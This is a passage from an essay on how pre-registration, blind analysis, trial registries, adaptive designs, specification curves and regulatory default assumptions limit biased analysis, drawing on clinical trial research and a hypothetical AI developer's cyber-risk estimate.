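The protocol consists mostly of instructions for doctors. The statistical analysis plan sets out the calculations, including many choices that the protocol leaves open. Suppose 60 of the 600 patients stop taking their tablets and 30 never return for the week-24 visit. The statisticians can count the 60 in the group the computer assigned them to, or leave them out. They can estimate the 30 missing readings from earlier ones, or assume that those patients did not improve. If the people who stopped the pill were mostly those it had failed to help, leaving them out would make the pill look better than it is.

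Drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common international standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its 1998 statistical guideline, E9, covers these choices. It tells companies to finish the analysis plan before they break the treatment code and to record both dates. It also allows a *blind review*, in which statisticians examine the data without knowing who received which treatment. In the invented trial, they would see the 30 missing readings and perhaps a reading that is physically impossible. They could update the plan to deal with both problems without knowing which solution would favour the pill.

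The database lock comes before the code break for a similar reason. Staff who knew which patients took the pill could query suspicious readings in that group and leave equally suspicious ones in the other. That would bias the comparison, much like the physicists' one-sided search for bugs.

Even a detailed plan can leave the question unclear. Suppose a pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people who keep taking it, and a fifth of patients stop and return to their old readings. The effect of prescribing the pill is then 8 points, and the effect of taking it as directed is 10. Both numbers are correct, so a company that has not said which effect it will estimate can choose the larger afterwards. Under E9(R1), an addendum to the ICH guideline, companies should define in advance the effect they will estimate, which statisticians call the *estimand*. A full definition specifies the treatments,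 the patients, the measurement, the handling of events such as stopping the pill, and the figure that summarises the difference between the groups. Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* lists the addendum among the guidelines the ICH finalised at a meeting in Singapore.

### The rules on registration

In 1997, the US Congress passed a law creating the American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. It covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*).

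Medical journals then gave researchers a stronger reason to register. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would publish trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered them in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICMJE requires registration on or before the day the first participant enrols and now accepts 22 registries. American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first enrolment.

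A further American law, passed in 2007, required companies to post their results as well. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not phase 1 drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices. Companies generally have one year from the *primary completion date*, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. They must report how many patients took part at each stage, the primary and secondary outcomes, the statistical tests and the side effects. A 2016 regulation also requires them to post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a Bennett Institute website that tracks compliance, says the law effectively came into force only for trials with results due after January 2018.

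These reporting duties do not regulate how a company designs or conducts its trial. The company in the example could register "blood pressure" and still meet the deadline by posting one of its 16 possible outcomes.

Many companies do not post their trial results. On 30 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, according to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The agency had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that companies that ignore the law risk fines, injunctions or prosecution, but the reminders asked only for voluntary compliance. The FDA has since gone further in a few cases. Its latest formal letters, in October, went to Duchesnay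 and Addex Pharma, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026). The European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce the disclosure of results, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

ICH guidelines are usually recommendations, but a country can give them legal force. *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), states that compliance with the principles of the ICH guideline on good clinical practice became a legal requirement on 28 April 2026. The requirement does not cover the rest of the guideline.

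American regulators may soon rely more heavily on each company's analysis plan. The FDA has traditionally expected two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* summarises a draft policy of June 2026 under which the agency would more often accept one main trial with other confirmatory evidence. A useless drug would seem to work about once in 40 attempts in a single trial, but only about once in 1,600 (40 × 40) in two independent trials. The confirmatory evidence therefore has to replace the second trial's protection against false positives, and it cannot do so if the company has also chosen the main trial's outcome measure after seeing the data. Under the draft, the FDA would consider whether the analysis was pre-specified when judging the evidence.

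### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin asked whether large American heart trials became less likely to succeed after registration began. They collected 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a government agency, had funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year and had cardiovascular risk, disease or death as its primary outcome. They recalculated the effect on the primary outcome of each trial by the same method and called the result null if the 95% confidence interval included the value for no effect.

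| Result on the primary outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. If the true rate of success had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 2,000.

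The secondary outcomes suggest how registration could have caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome.

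Kaplan and Irvin's comparison cannot isolate registration as the cause, because every registered trial came out after every unregistered one. Other changes around 2000 could explain the counts equally well. To rule these out, they would have needed to compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, and even then, more careful researchers might have been more likely to register.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. A new drug is less likely to beat an effective drug than to beat a placebo, but about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo. Industry money could have made results more favourable, but 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support and most still had null results. Researchers might have left null results unpublished in earlier decades, but a previous review had found that 97% of the agency's large trials were published.

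Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for an added treatment to help. The NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin doubt a third explanation, a shortage of effective new drugs, because regulators had already approved the treatments under test. That argument is weak because several of the later trials tested hormone replacement or vitamins against heart disease, and approval for another use does not make a treatment likely to work for heart disease.

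The trials' primary outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. This does not account for the whole drop, because among the trials that counted deaths or serious illness, 7 of 14 early ones succeeded but only 1 of 21 later ones did.

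The registered trials are also not a full test of pre-registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, even if patients had already enrolled. Eighteen of the 25 had received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so many probably registered while already under way. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot call the relationship causal. Their results are what one would expect if registration stopped researchers from choosing outcomes afterwards, but they do not show how much of the fall it caused.

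### Outcomes that changed before publication

Researchers can look for the suspected behaviour more directly by comparing each trial's registered plan with its published report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They used a protocol from before the trial began or, if they could not find one, the registry entry. Only 29 of the 67 trials had such a protocol publicly available.

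Goldacre and colleagues judged the trials against CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals appeared to endorse. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial has begun if they disclose and explain the change, so the team counted any disclosed change as correct reporting. One researcher checked each trial, a second verified the work and a senior colleague repeated it. When they found an undisclosed change or a missing outcome, they sent the journal a short correction letter.

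| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The papers did worse on secondary outcomes, correctly reporting 55% of the 818 that the researchers had specified in advance. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. An analyst who drops some planned results and adds unplanned ones has the same freedom as the invented company with its 16 versions of blood pressure.

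The share of trials that needed a letter, 87%, overstates the risk of bias, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require one. For example, a trial of a hepatitis C treatment had registered two primary outcomes, including the number of patients who stopped because of side effects. The *New England Journal of Medicine* presented this as a secondary outcome. Only one of 624 patients had stopped, so the change did not make the drug look safer than it was. Another registered outcome was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The editors replied that their paper contained this result, but they pointed to a measurement from the fourth week of the 12-week treatment.

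The journals disagreed with Goldacre and colleagues about more than individual cases. The *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, but their papers included unplanned ones. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average of 150 days, and left the trials' researchers to reply.

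The most serious objection came from editors at the *Annals*, who argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, and CONSORT already allows researchers to correct them openly, but papers in the *Annals* identified only 6% of their new outcomes as new. The editors also incorrectly claimed that COMPare required the registry and paper to match word for word. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, and disclose that they added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol.

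Their counts do not measure how often a switch helped the researchers, so they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined how switching affected the results and found that it favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they often could not see the results that researchers had left out.

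### Late, vague and altered entries

Later studies find the same problem. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, 249 of them before the trial began. In 76 papers, the primary outcome differed from the registered one. Of the 56 discrepancies that remained after excluding 20 trials registered late, 32 favoured a statistically significant result. In 15 cases the researchers had dropped a non-significant registered outcome, and in 13 they had introduced a significant new one. Honest corrections would probably not favour significant results so often.

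Trial registries record the date of each change to an entry, which can be more informative than the change itself. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found 51 trials whose registered outcomes had changed substantially. Researchers recorded 31 of these changes after the primary completion date, 19 after publication, and only one while patients were still enrolling. For 46 of the 51 trials, they did not acknowledge the change in either the registry or the paper. Some researchers may have decided on the change earlier and updated the registry late, but readers can't distinguish them from researchers who decided after seeing the results.

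Late registration causes a similar difficulty, because an entry written after the data have begun to arrive may already reflect them. Blanco and colleagues studied 176 trials from 2019 to 2021 that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* without registering them properly in advance. Of these, 146 were registered late, by a median of 193 days, 23 were not registered at all, and seven were in a registry that the editors do not accept. Because the study included only trials with this defect, its figures do not measure how common it is. Estimates vary by field and country. Blanco and colleagues cite recent studies in which 59% of rheumatology trials and 69% of Swiss trials were registered in advance.

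Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one paper in six openly disclosed the defect. Researchers on 72 late-registered trials had answered a question from *The BMJ* about whether they had registered in advance, and 60 of the 72 answers were a false yes. Some may have misunderstood the question. But Blanco and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that researchers sometimes change the start date in the registry to make a late entry look early. For this reason, Blanco and colleagues took the date of first enrolment from the manuscript rather than the registry.

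An early registry entry is of little use if it is vague or if other documents contradict it. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in the protocol. The trial's researchers could have reported whichever set suited the results. *Annals* editors cited vague and mistaken entries as a reason to rely on protocols, but none of the protocols for the journal's five trials was public. Goldacre and colleagues recommend that the paper instead state that its outcomes were not adequately specified in advance.

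These defects can leave very few trials that a reader can check. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Thirteen had registered in advance, and only four of those had registered a single primary outcome and reported it unchanged. The 13 were better than the others in several ways. For example, 62% of them analysed patients in their originally assigned groups, compared with 21% of the unregistered trials. However, they were also larger and more often involved several hospitals, so well-organised researchers may simply have been more likely to register.

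*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* recommends that peer reviewers and editors compare every paper with its protocol and registry entry, and that researchers make their analysis plans and dated amendments public. The comparison takes one to seven hours per trial, which is little work compared with running the trial. But journals rarely pay reviewers and editors for this time, which may be one reason *JAMA* considered inaccurate entries a matter for the registries.

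### Adaptive trials

A company may have good reasons to change a trial while it is running. It may have misjudged how many patients it needs, or one of two doses may turn out to be harmful. In an *adaptive* trial, the company states in the protocol which features it may change, when it will look at the data and what rule it expects to follow. The ICH endorsed a draft guideline on these trials in June 2025, and the FDA released it for comment as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft covers only planned changes. A change made because of unexpected interim results is an ordinary deviation from the protocol, even if an independent committee proposed it.

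The changes can include stopping early, enrolling more patients, concentrating on one group of patients, dropping a dose and assigning more patients to one treatment. All of them require interim looks at the data, and each look gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective. Suppose the blood pressure trial tests for a difference halfway through and again at the end, each time at the usual 5% level. A useless pill would then produce a significant difference in about 8.3% of trials. The company can keep the total at 5% by planning both tests in advance and using a significance level of about 2.9% for each. According to the FDA draft, a company that adjusts the number of patients in response to the estimated effect, then analyses the data as if the number had been fixed, can more than double the chance of a false success.

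Trials that stop early also exaggerate the drug's effect on average, because a trial is most likely to stop when its early results happen to be extreme. The company needs a method that corrects for this, and under the draft it is expected to choose that method before the trial begins.

The people running the trial should not learn the interim results. An independent committee usually reviews them and recommends whether to continue. Even its recommendation can reveal something, since an instruction to enrol 200 more patients suggests that the effect is smaller than the company had hoped. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes a precaution from the agency's existing guidance, which is to tell hospitals only that the trial has not reached its target and to keep the new target secret. A company can also adjust the number of patients without learning whether the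 treatment works if it uses blinded data, for instance when blood pressure varies more than expected across all the patients.

The FDA draft asks companies to justify an adaptive design and to limit the number of adaptations in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that industry groups object to an adaptive trial needing more justification than a conventional one. The extra justification seems reasonable when several features can change at once, because each additional option makes it harder for a regulator to tell whether the interim results influenced something they should not have. It is harder to defend for a single planned interim analysis with a fixed stopping rule, which may add very little uncertainty, according to the draft.

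A company does not always have to follow its own adaptation rule. The draft describes a trial that starts with two doses and plans to continue with the more effective one. If the doses work equally well at the interim analysis but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be free to choose the lower dose, regardless of the effectiveness rule. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods that remain valid when the committee departs from the rule.

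One such method analyses the patients from before and after the interim look separately, and combines the two results with weights that the company fixed at the start:

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

Z₁ and Z₂ are the results of the two stages, each measured in standard deviations from no effect. If the pill is useless, each varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so does their weighted sum. This remains true if the company doubles the number of patients in the second stage after seeing Z₁, because the new patients' results do not depend on the earlier ones. With equal weights of 0.707, results of 1.5 and 1.6 combine to 2.19, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. If the company also chooses between two doses, it must correct for having had two chances to succeed. It may choose the dose and the size of the second stage after seeing Z₁, but it must fix the weights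 and the correction beforehand.

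## What blinding prevents and what pre-registration prevents

A well-run drug trial uses both pre-registration and blinding, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. In a blind analysis, the analysts may change the method as often as they like, but they cannot see how a change affects the result. Pre-registration fixes the method in advance but lets the analysts see the result.

Analysts can use either practice, both or neither. The table shows where each combination still allows the three kinds of bias that Klein and Roodman describe.

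| Method | Result | Choice of inputs | Exclusion of data | Decision to stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Visible (no safeguard) | Open | Open | Open |
| Free | Hidden (blind analysis) | Closed until unblinding | Closed until unblinding | Closed until unblinding |
| Fixed | Visible (pre-registration) | Open where the plan is vague | Open where the plan is vague | Open |
| Fixed | Hidden (both) | Closed until unblinding, then open where the plan is vague | Closed until unblinding, then open where the plan is vague | Closed until unblinding, then open |

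Pre-registration does little to control when an analyst stops looking for mistakes, because a plan specifies the calculations but not how long to spend checking them. The developer in the hypothetical cyber example could have registered its method and still checked a high estimate more thoroughly than a low one.

Blinding works fully only if the analysts cannot guess which way a choice will move the answer. KTeV gave its result a random sign for this reason. In the cyber example the direction is obvious, because fewer attackers always means a smaller loss. Analysts who could not see the total could therefore still have preferred 160 attackers to 200. Blinding also does not stop a team from publishing only the results it likes, a problem that trial registries address.

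### Changing the plan without seeing the answer

Suppose a psychologist registers a test of whether pupils with higher IQ scores do better at mathematics, then finds that a third of the pupils got full marks because the maths test was too easy. The registered method assumes that scores spread out on both sides of the average, so another method would suit these data better. But if the psychologist switches, other researchers will regard the analysis as *exploratory* (able to suggest an idea but not test it) rather than *confirmatory* (a test of a prediction).

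Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers object to this in *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that summarises their paper. They argue that pre-registration treats a sensible repair the same way as a hunt for a significant result. In their solution, a data manager shuffles the maths scores among the pupils and gives the shuffled file to an analyst. The analyst can still see that many scores are at the maximum and choose a method that allows for it, but any link between IQ and maths in the file is due to chance. Once the analyst has settled on a method, the manager hands over the real scores, and the analyst runs the method unchanged.

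In the invented drug trial, the company could exploit the 16 versions of blood pressure only by choosing among them after seeing the results. If it picks one without seeing any results, a useless pill has only a one in 40 chance of seeming to work, no matter how late the company picks.

Shuffling hides everything about the link between the two columns, including whether it follows a straight line or a curve. An analyst who needs to know the shape of the link cannot choose the right method while blinded. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers think it is ideal to use blinding and pre-registration together. In *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, Wagenmakers (2023) compares a registered plan to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, and worries that the ropes may be a little too tight.

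Writing in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) call for researchers well beyond physics to adopt blind analysis. They claim that it filters out bias and also makes investigators consider that the opposite of what they expect may be true. They see two obstacles to its adoption. Researchers have to find a way to hide the result in each kind of data without hiding what the analysts need, and they need a reason to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the result they want. A developer with a model waiting for release has even less reason to adopt it than most academics do.

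In an interview with Stanford News, MacCoun says blind analysis would be especially valuable in politicised research and in court, where expert witnesses could apply their preferred methods to blinded data. An expert paid by one side is in much the same position as a developer's risk analyst. MacCoun thinks researchers who decide against blinding should say so, but he does not want to make it compulsory. One objection is that a blinded team might miss harm to patients in a trial. He replies that a separate team can monitor safety with full knowledge of the results.

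### The experiment with 120 teams

MacCoun and Perlmutter also wanted researchers to test whether these safeguards work, and the Many-Analysts Religion Project did so in part. It gave 120 teams of researchers the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries, and asked whether religious people report higher well-being and whether this depends on how normal and desirable religion is in their country. It randomly assigned 61 teams to pre-register an analysis and the other 59 to prepare theirs on a copy of the data with the well-being scores shuffled within each country. Each team then received the real data and carried out its plan.

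Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) report in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* that the blinded teams departed from their plans less often and in fewer respects than the teams that pre-registered. The Bayes factor was 71.4, so the data were about 71 times as probable if blinding reduces deviations as they would be if it made no difference. An earlier summary by the organisers, Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, puts the estimated chance of a deviation at 38% for teams that pre-registered and 20% for blinded teams. Ten of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding data had pre-registered.

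The organisers had also expected blinding to save time, because the blinded teams did not have to write a separate plan. They found strong evidence against this, with a Bayes factor of 13.2 in favour of equal time. That figure compares equal time only with blinding being quicker, so it does not rule out that blinding is slower. The blinded teams averaged 33 hours and the others 24, but individual teams varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also did not show that blinded teams found the work less effortful or less frustrating.

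The experiment did not measure whether either method reduced bias. To measure that, the organisers would have needed to know the right answer, for instance by planting an effect of known size in artificial data. They would also have needed a group of teams with no safeguard, which they left out because they wanted a trustworthy answer to their questions about religion. The teams also had little reason to favour a particular result, since they became co-authors whatever they found.

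The number of deviations is a poor measure of bias. The blinded teams had seen almost everything about the data except the link they were testing, so they could include their adjustments in the plan. A pre-registered team could make the same adjustments only by deviating, and some deviations, such as removing people with impossible ages, improve the answer. The counts also depend on what the teams chose to report. The experiment does support the more modest claim that researchers who can work on altered data write plans they are more likely to keep. Having fewer deviations helps readers, who have to judge each one.

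### A plan that contains a mistake

Suppose the developer in the cyber example writes down its whole method before it assesses its next model. The analysts follow the plan exactly and estimate $12 million, again over the limit of $10 million. One of them then notices that the table of attackers they used covers 15 months, although the plan treats it as covering a year. Scaling the number of attackers down to 12 months lowers the estimate to $9.6 million.

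The developer could publish $12 million because its plan produced that figure. Nobody could accuse it of steering the result, but it would be publishing a number it knew to be wrong. Here the error is at least on the safe side. If the table had covered nine months and the plan had produced $9 million, the correct figure would have been $12 million, and a rule against changing the plan would have let the developer release the model. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues more generally that strict pre-registration can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and that deviating from a plan can make an analysis either more valid or less valid.

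The developer could instead publish only the corrected $9.6 million and explain the change. Anyone can check how many months a table covers, so the correction is sound. But the analysts might never have rechecked the table if their first answer had been $9 million.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, describe this problem in a project that repeated published social science experiments. The project's leaders asked the original researchers to approve the plans before anyone collected data. After seeing the new results, the original researchers still raised doubts about the data and found coding errors, some in their own code and some in the replicators'. The replicators fixed the clear mistakes but could not be sure that anyone would have found them if the results had been different. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen call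 the problem *biased debugging*, and approving the plans in advance did not prevent it.

The developer could also report both numbers, $12 million as planned and $9.6 million as corrected, much as Oser asks physicists to do when they find an error after unblinding. This adds one line and shows readers how much the correction matters. Willroth and Atherton (2024) accept that researchers often have legitimate reasons to deviate from a plan, and propose a standard template for reporting the changes.

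Reporting both numbers is the best of these choices, but it does not settle whether the developer may release the model, because the limit lies between them. The plan should specify which figure counts if the two disagree. When a mistake is as clear as a miscounted month, the corrected figure is the better estimate. It should count only after someone, preferably a person who has seen neither number, has looked equally hard for mistakes that would raise the total.

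In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017) used both pre-registration and blinding to test the claim that people's slowest responses in simple tasks predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones. They registered a plan, then gave Vandekerckhove data on 916 people with the memory test scores shuffled. He found that the plan contradicted itself, because it treated two quantities as independent although one determined the other. He corrected this while still blind, so he could not have chosen the correction to favour either answer.

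After Vandekerckhove received the real scores, the team found a typing error in the code that labelled task types. They corrected and disclosed it, and argued that the analysis was still a fair test because there was only one way to fix the error.

A more serious problem was that the plan had assumed that people with better memories would respond faster, and in the real data they were, if anything, slightly slower. Vandekerckhove could not have noticed this earlier, because shuffling the scores removes that relationship. The team reported the planned analysis, with Bayes factors against the claim of 64 for easy tasks and 222 for hard ones. They also reported an exploratory analysis without the assumption, which gave Bayes factors of 6.3 and 20. Both analyses count against the claim, but the planned one made the evidence look at least ten times stronger.

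### Whether a plan helps if the model is poor

A mistaken assumption can also lie in the theory behind a plan, and Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that pre-registration cannot make up for a poor theory. They distinguish two versions of the case for pre-registration. The strong version is that it solves statistical problems, such as the extra false positives that come from running many tests. They reply that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, so better statistics achieve little when the match is weak. The weak version is that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories and methods. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this.

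The cyber calculation could have such a fault because it multiplies the number of extra successful attacks by the average loss per success. If the criminals who use the model tend to attack the largest companies, the true loss will be higher than this estimate. The developer could register the formula, follow it and still underestimate the loss every time.

*Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, defends pre-registration as harm reduction, a public health term for making a dangerous habit safer without expecting people to give it up. A registered plan would not improve weak theories, but it would limit how far researchers could bend the results of testing them. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* replies that a statistical test is not evidence for a hypothesis suggested by the same data, and adds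 that blinding can also prevent this double use of data. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* holds that registered claims are worth more when they are more specific. That partly concedes the objection, since researchers need a good theory to make a specific prediction.

Szollosi and colleagues are right that a plan does not make a model valid, but it can still limit motivated estimation, unless the developer chose the model because it gives low answers. Analysts who have already assessed three similar models know roughly which formula will produce a low figure, and can register that one. Blinding would not stop them either, because it hides only the new result, and they would remember the old ones.

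Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?*, questions whether a record of past plans helps readers more than openness about the current work, including clear reasons for each choice. Clear reasons would not have been enough in the cyber example, where the developer had a good reason for each of its four reductions. Readers would have learned more from seeing the results of the other defensible choices.

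### Specification curves and replication

A *specification curve* gives readers this information. Analysts list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and plot the results from lowest to highest. In the cyber example, each of the four inputs has an original and a reduced value, which makes 16 combinations.

| Inputs reduced by 20% | Number of combinations | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
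| None | 1 | $20.0 million |
| One | 4 | $16.0 million |
| Two | 6 | $12.8 million |
| Three | 4 | $10.2 million |
| All four | 1 | $8.2 million |

Only one of the 16 combinations is under the limit of $10 million, and it is the one the developer chose. If the analysts also allow each input to rise by 20%, there are 81 combinations, from $8.2 million to $41 million, and still only one is under the limit. These shares are not probabilities, because some combinations may be much more plausible than others.

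A specification curve shows how much the analyst's choices could change the result, whereas blinding and pre-registration limit what can influence those choices. The curve can also be biased by which options are included. A developer that lists only reductions will get a curve that stops at $20 million, so someone has to settle the list before seeing the results. And because every combination uses the same formula, an error in the formula will not show up in the curve.

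Separate teams of analysts can produce a similar range without a list. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. The middle estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to receive a red card, but the answers ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very large effect. Any of these teams could have registered its plan, followed it honestly and published its answer, and readers would not have known about the other 28. The range was much narrower for the religion project's main question, where all 99 estimates that the organisers could put on a common scale showed a positive link.

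In an independent replication, other researchers repeat a study, usually with new data. They may discover that the first result was biased, but only after people have relied on it. They may also repeat the bias. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2017), in *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias*, point out that the biases in different studies cannot cancel out if the researchers in a field all lean the same way. Three developers that each wanted a low estimate could confirm one another's figures and all be wrong.

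Replicators can use blinding as well. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest sending the original researchers the finished code and a shuffled copy of the new data, and asking for their objections before showing them the result. They admit that this would not settle every dispute. For example, some of the original researchers in their project thought that participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk had changed too much for any new sample to be comparable.

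## Risk assessment methods fixed by regulators before the results

Most scientists can decide whether to blind or register an analysis, but a regulated company often has no such choice. The regulator may specify how to estimate a risk before anyone knows what result the method will give for a particular product. People who, in principle, have no stake in the result then make the analyst's choices, instead of people who want a low estimate.

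American chemical regulators adopted this idea in the 1980s. Bank regulators instead began to let banks use their own risk models in the 1990s, and have spent much of the time since then restricting those models.

### Default assumptions about chemicals

To judge whether a chemical causes cancer in people, an assessor usually has to rely on experiments that give rats far higher doses than people ever receive. The experiments cannot show how the results apply to people at lower doses, so the assessor has to make an assumption about that.

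Suppose a solvent causes tumours in 10% of rats that receive 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. People take in 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram a day, and the acceptance limit is one extra cancer per million people. If risk is proportional to dose, and a milligram per kilogram has the same effect on a person as on a rat, the risk is 0.10 × 0.0005/100, or 0.5 in a million. An assessor could instead compare doses by body surface area. Because a person weighs about 200 times as much as a rat, this multiplies the estimate by the cube root of 200, or about 5.8. The assessor could also assume that the body repairs the damage from very small doses.

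| Assumption | Extra cancers per million people | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to dose, scaled by body weight | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risk proportional to dose, scaled by body surface | 2.9 | No |
| No effect below a certain dose | 0 | Yes |

Competent scientists defended different methods of scaling doses from animals to humans. In the early 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scaled by body surface area and the Food and Drug Administration by body weight, so the two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same rat data.

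Congress asked for advice on how agencies should assess such risks. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (National Research Council, 1983) recommended *uniform inference guidelines* for all the agencies. An inference guideline states in advance which assumption, called a *default*, assessors should make when the data do not settle a question. Assessors apply the default to every substance unless they have good evidence that a particular one behaves differently. For the solvent, one guideline would settle the scaling and another would settle what to assume about how risk changes at low doses.

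An assessor who chooses a scaling rule for one solvent can see which choice puts the solvent under the limit, and so can the manufacturer and the officials who will have to defend the decision. When an agency chooses a rule in advance for all future substances, it is much harder to tell which products the rule will help. The committee also expected guidelines to make assessments more consistent and predictable, and to let outside scientists review each assumption once instead of in every dispute.

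The committee rejected proposals to move risk assessment from the regulatory agencies to a separate body. In its recommendations, available from the National Academies Press, it said the main difficulty was sparse and uncertain knowledge of the hazards, and that reorganising the agencies would not supply the missing data. It also asked for a standing mechanism to revise the methods, because written guidelines can preserve outdated science.

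A default is partly a policy choice. Where the science was unclear, the EPA mostly chose assumptions more likely to overstate a risk than understate it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a lower risk estimate, usually the company that makes the substance. In the cyber example, by contrast, the developer needed only a plausible reason for each of its four reductions.

### When the evidence justifies a departure

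The 1983 committee wanted the guidelines to be flexible, but if assessors may drop a default whenever they find a reason, their motives can influence the estimate again. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a later National Research Council report, proposed that assessors drop a default only when the evidence makes the alternative clearly superior.

An agency can go further and specify in advance what evidence a company must produce to depart from the default. Some substances, including one found in citrus oil, cause kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or in mice. Male rats make a protein that builds up in their kidneys when they are exposed to these substances, and people do not make it. In 1991 the EPA decided that such tumours should not count as evidence of a human cancer risk if an assessor could first show three things. The substance had to increase the number of protein droplets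 in the kidney cells of male rats, the droplets had to consist of this particular protein, and the kidneys had to show other stages of the same damage.

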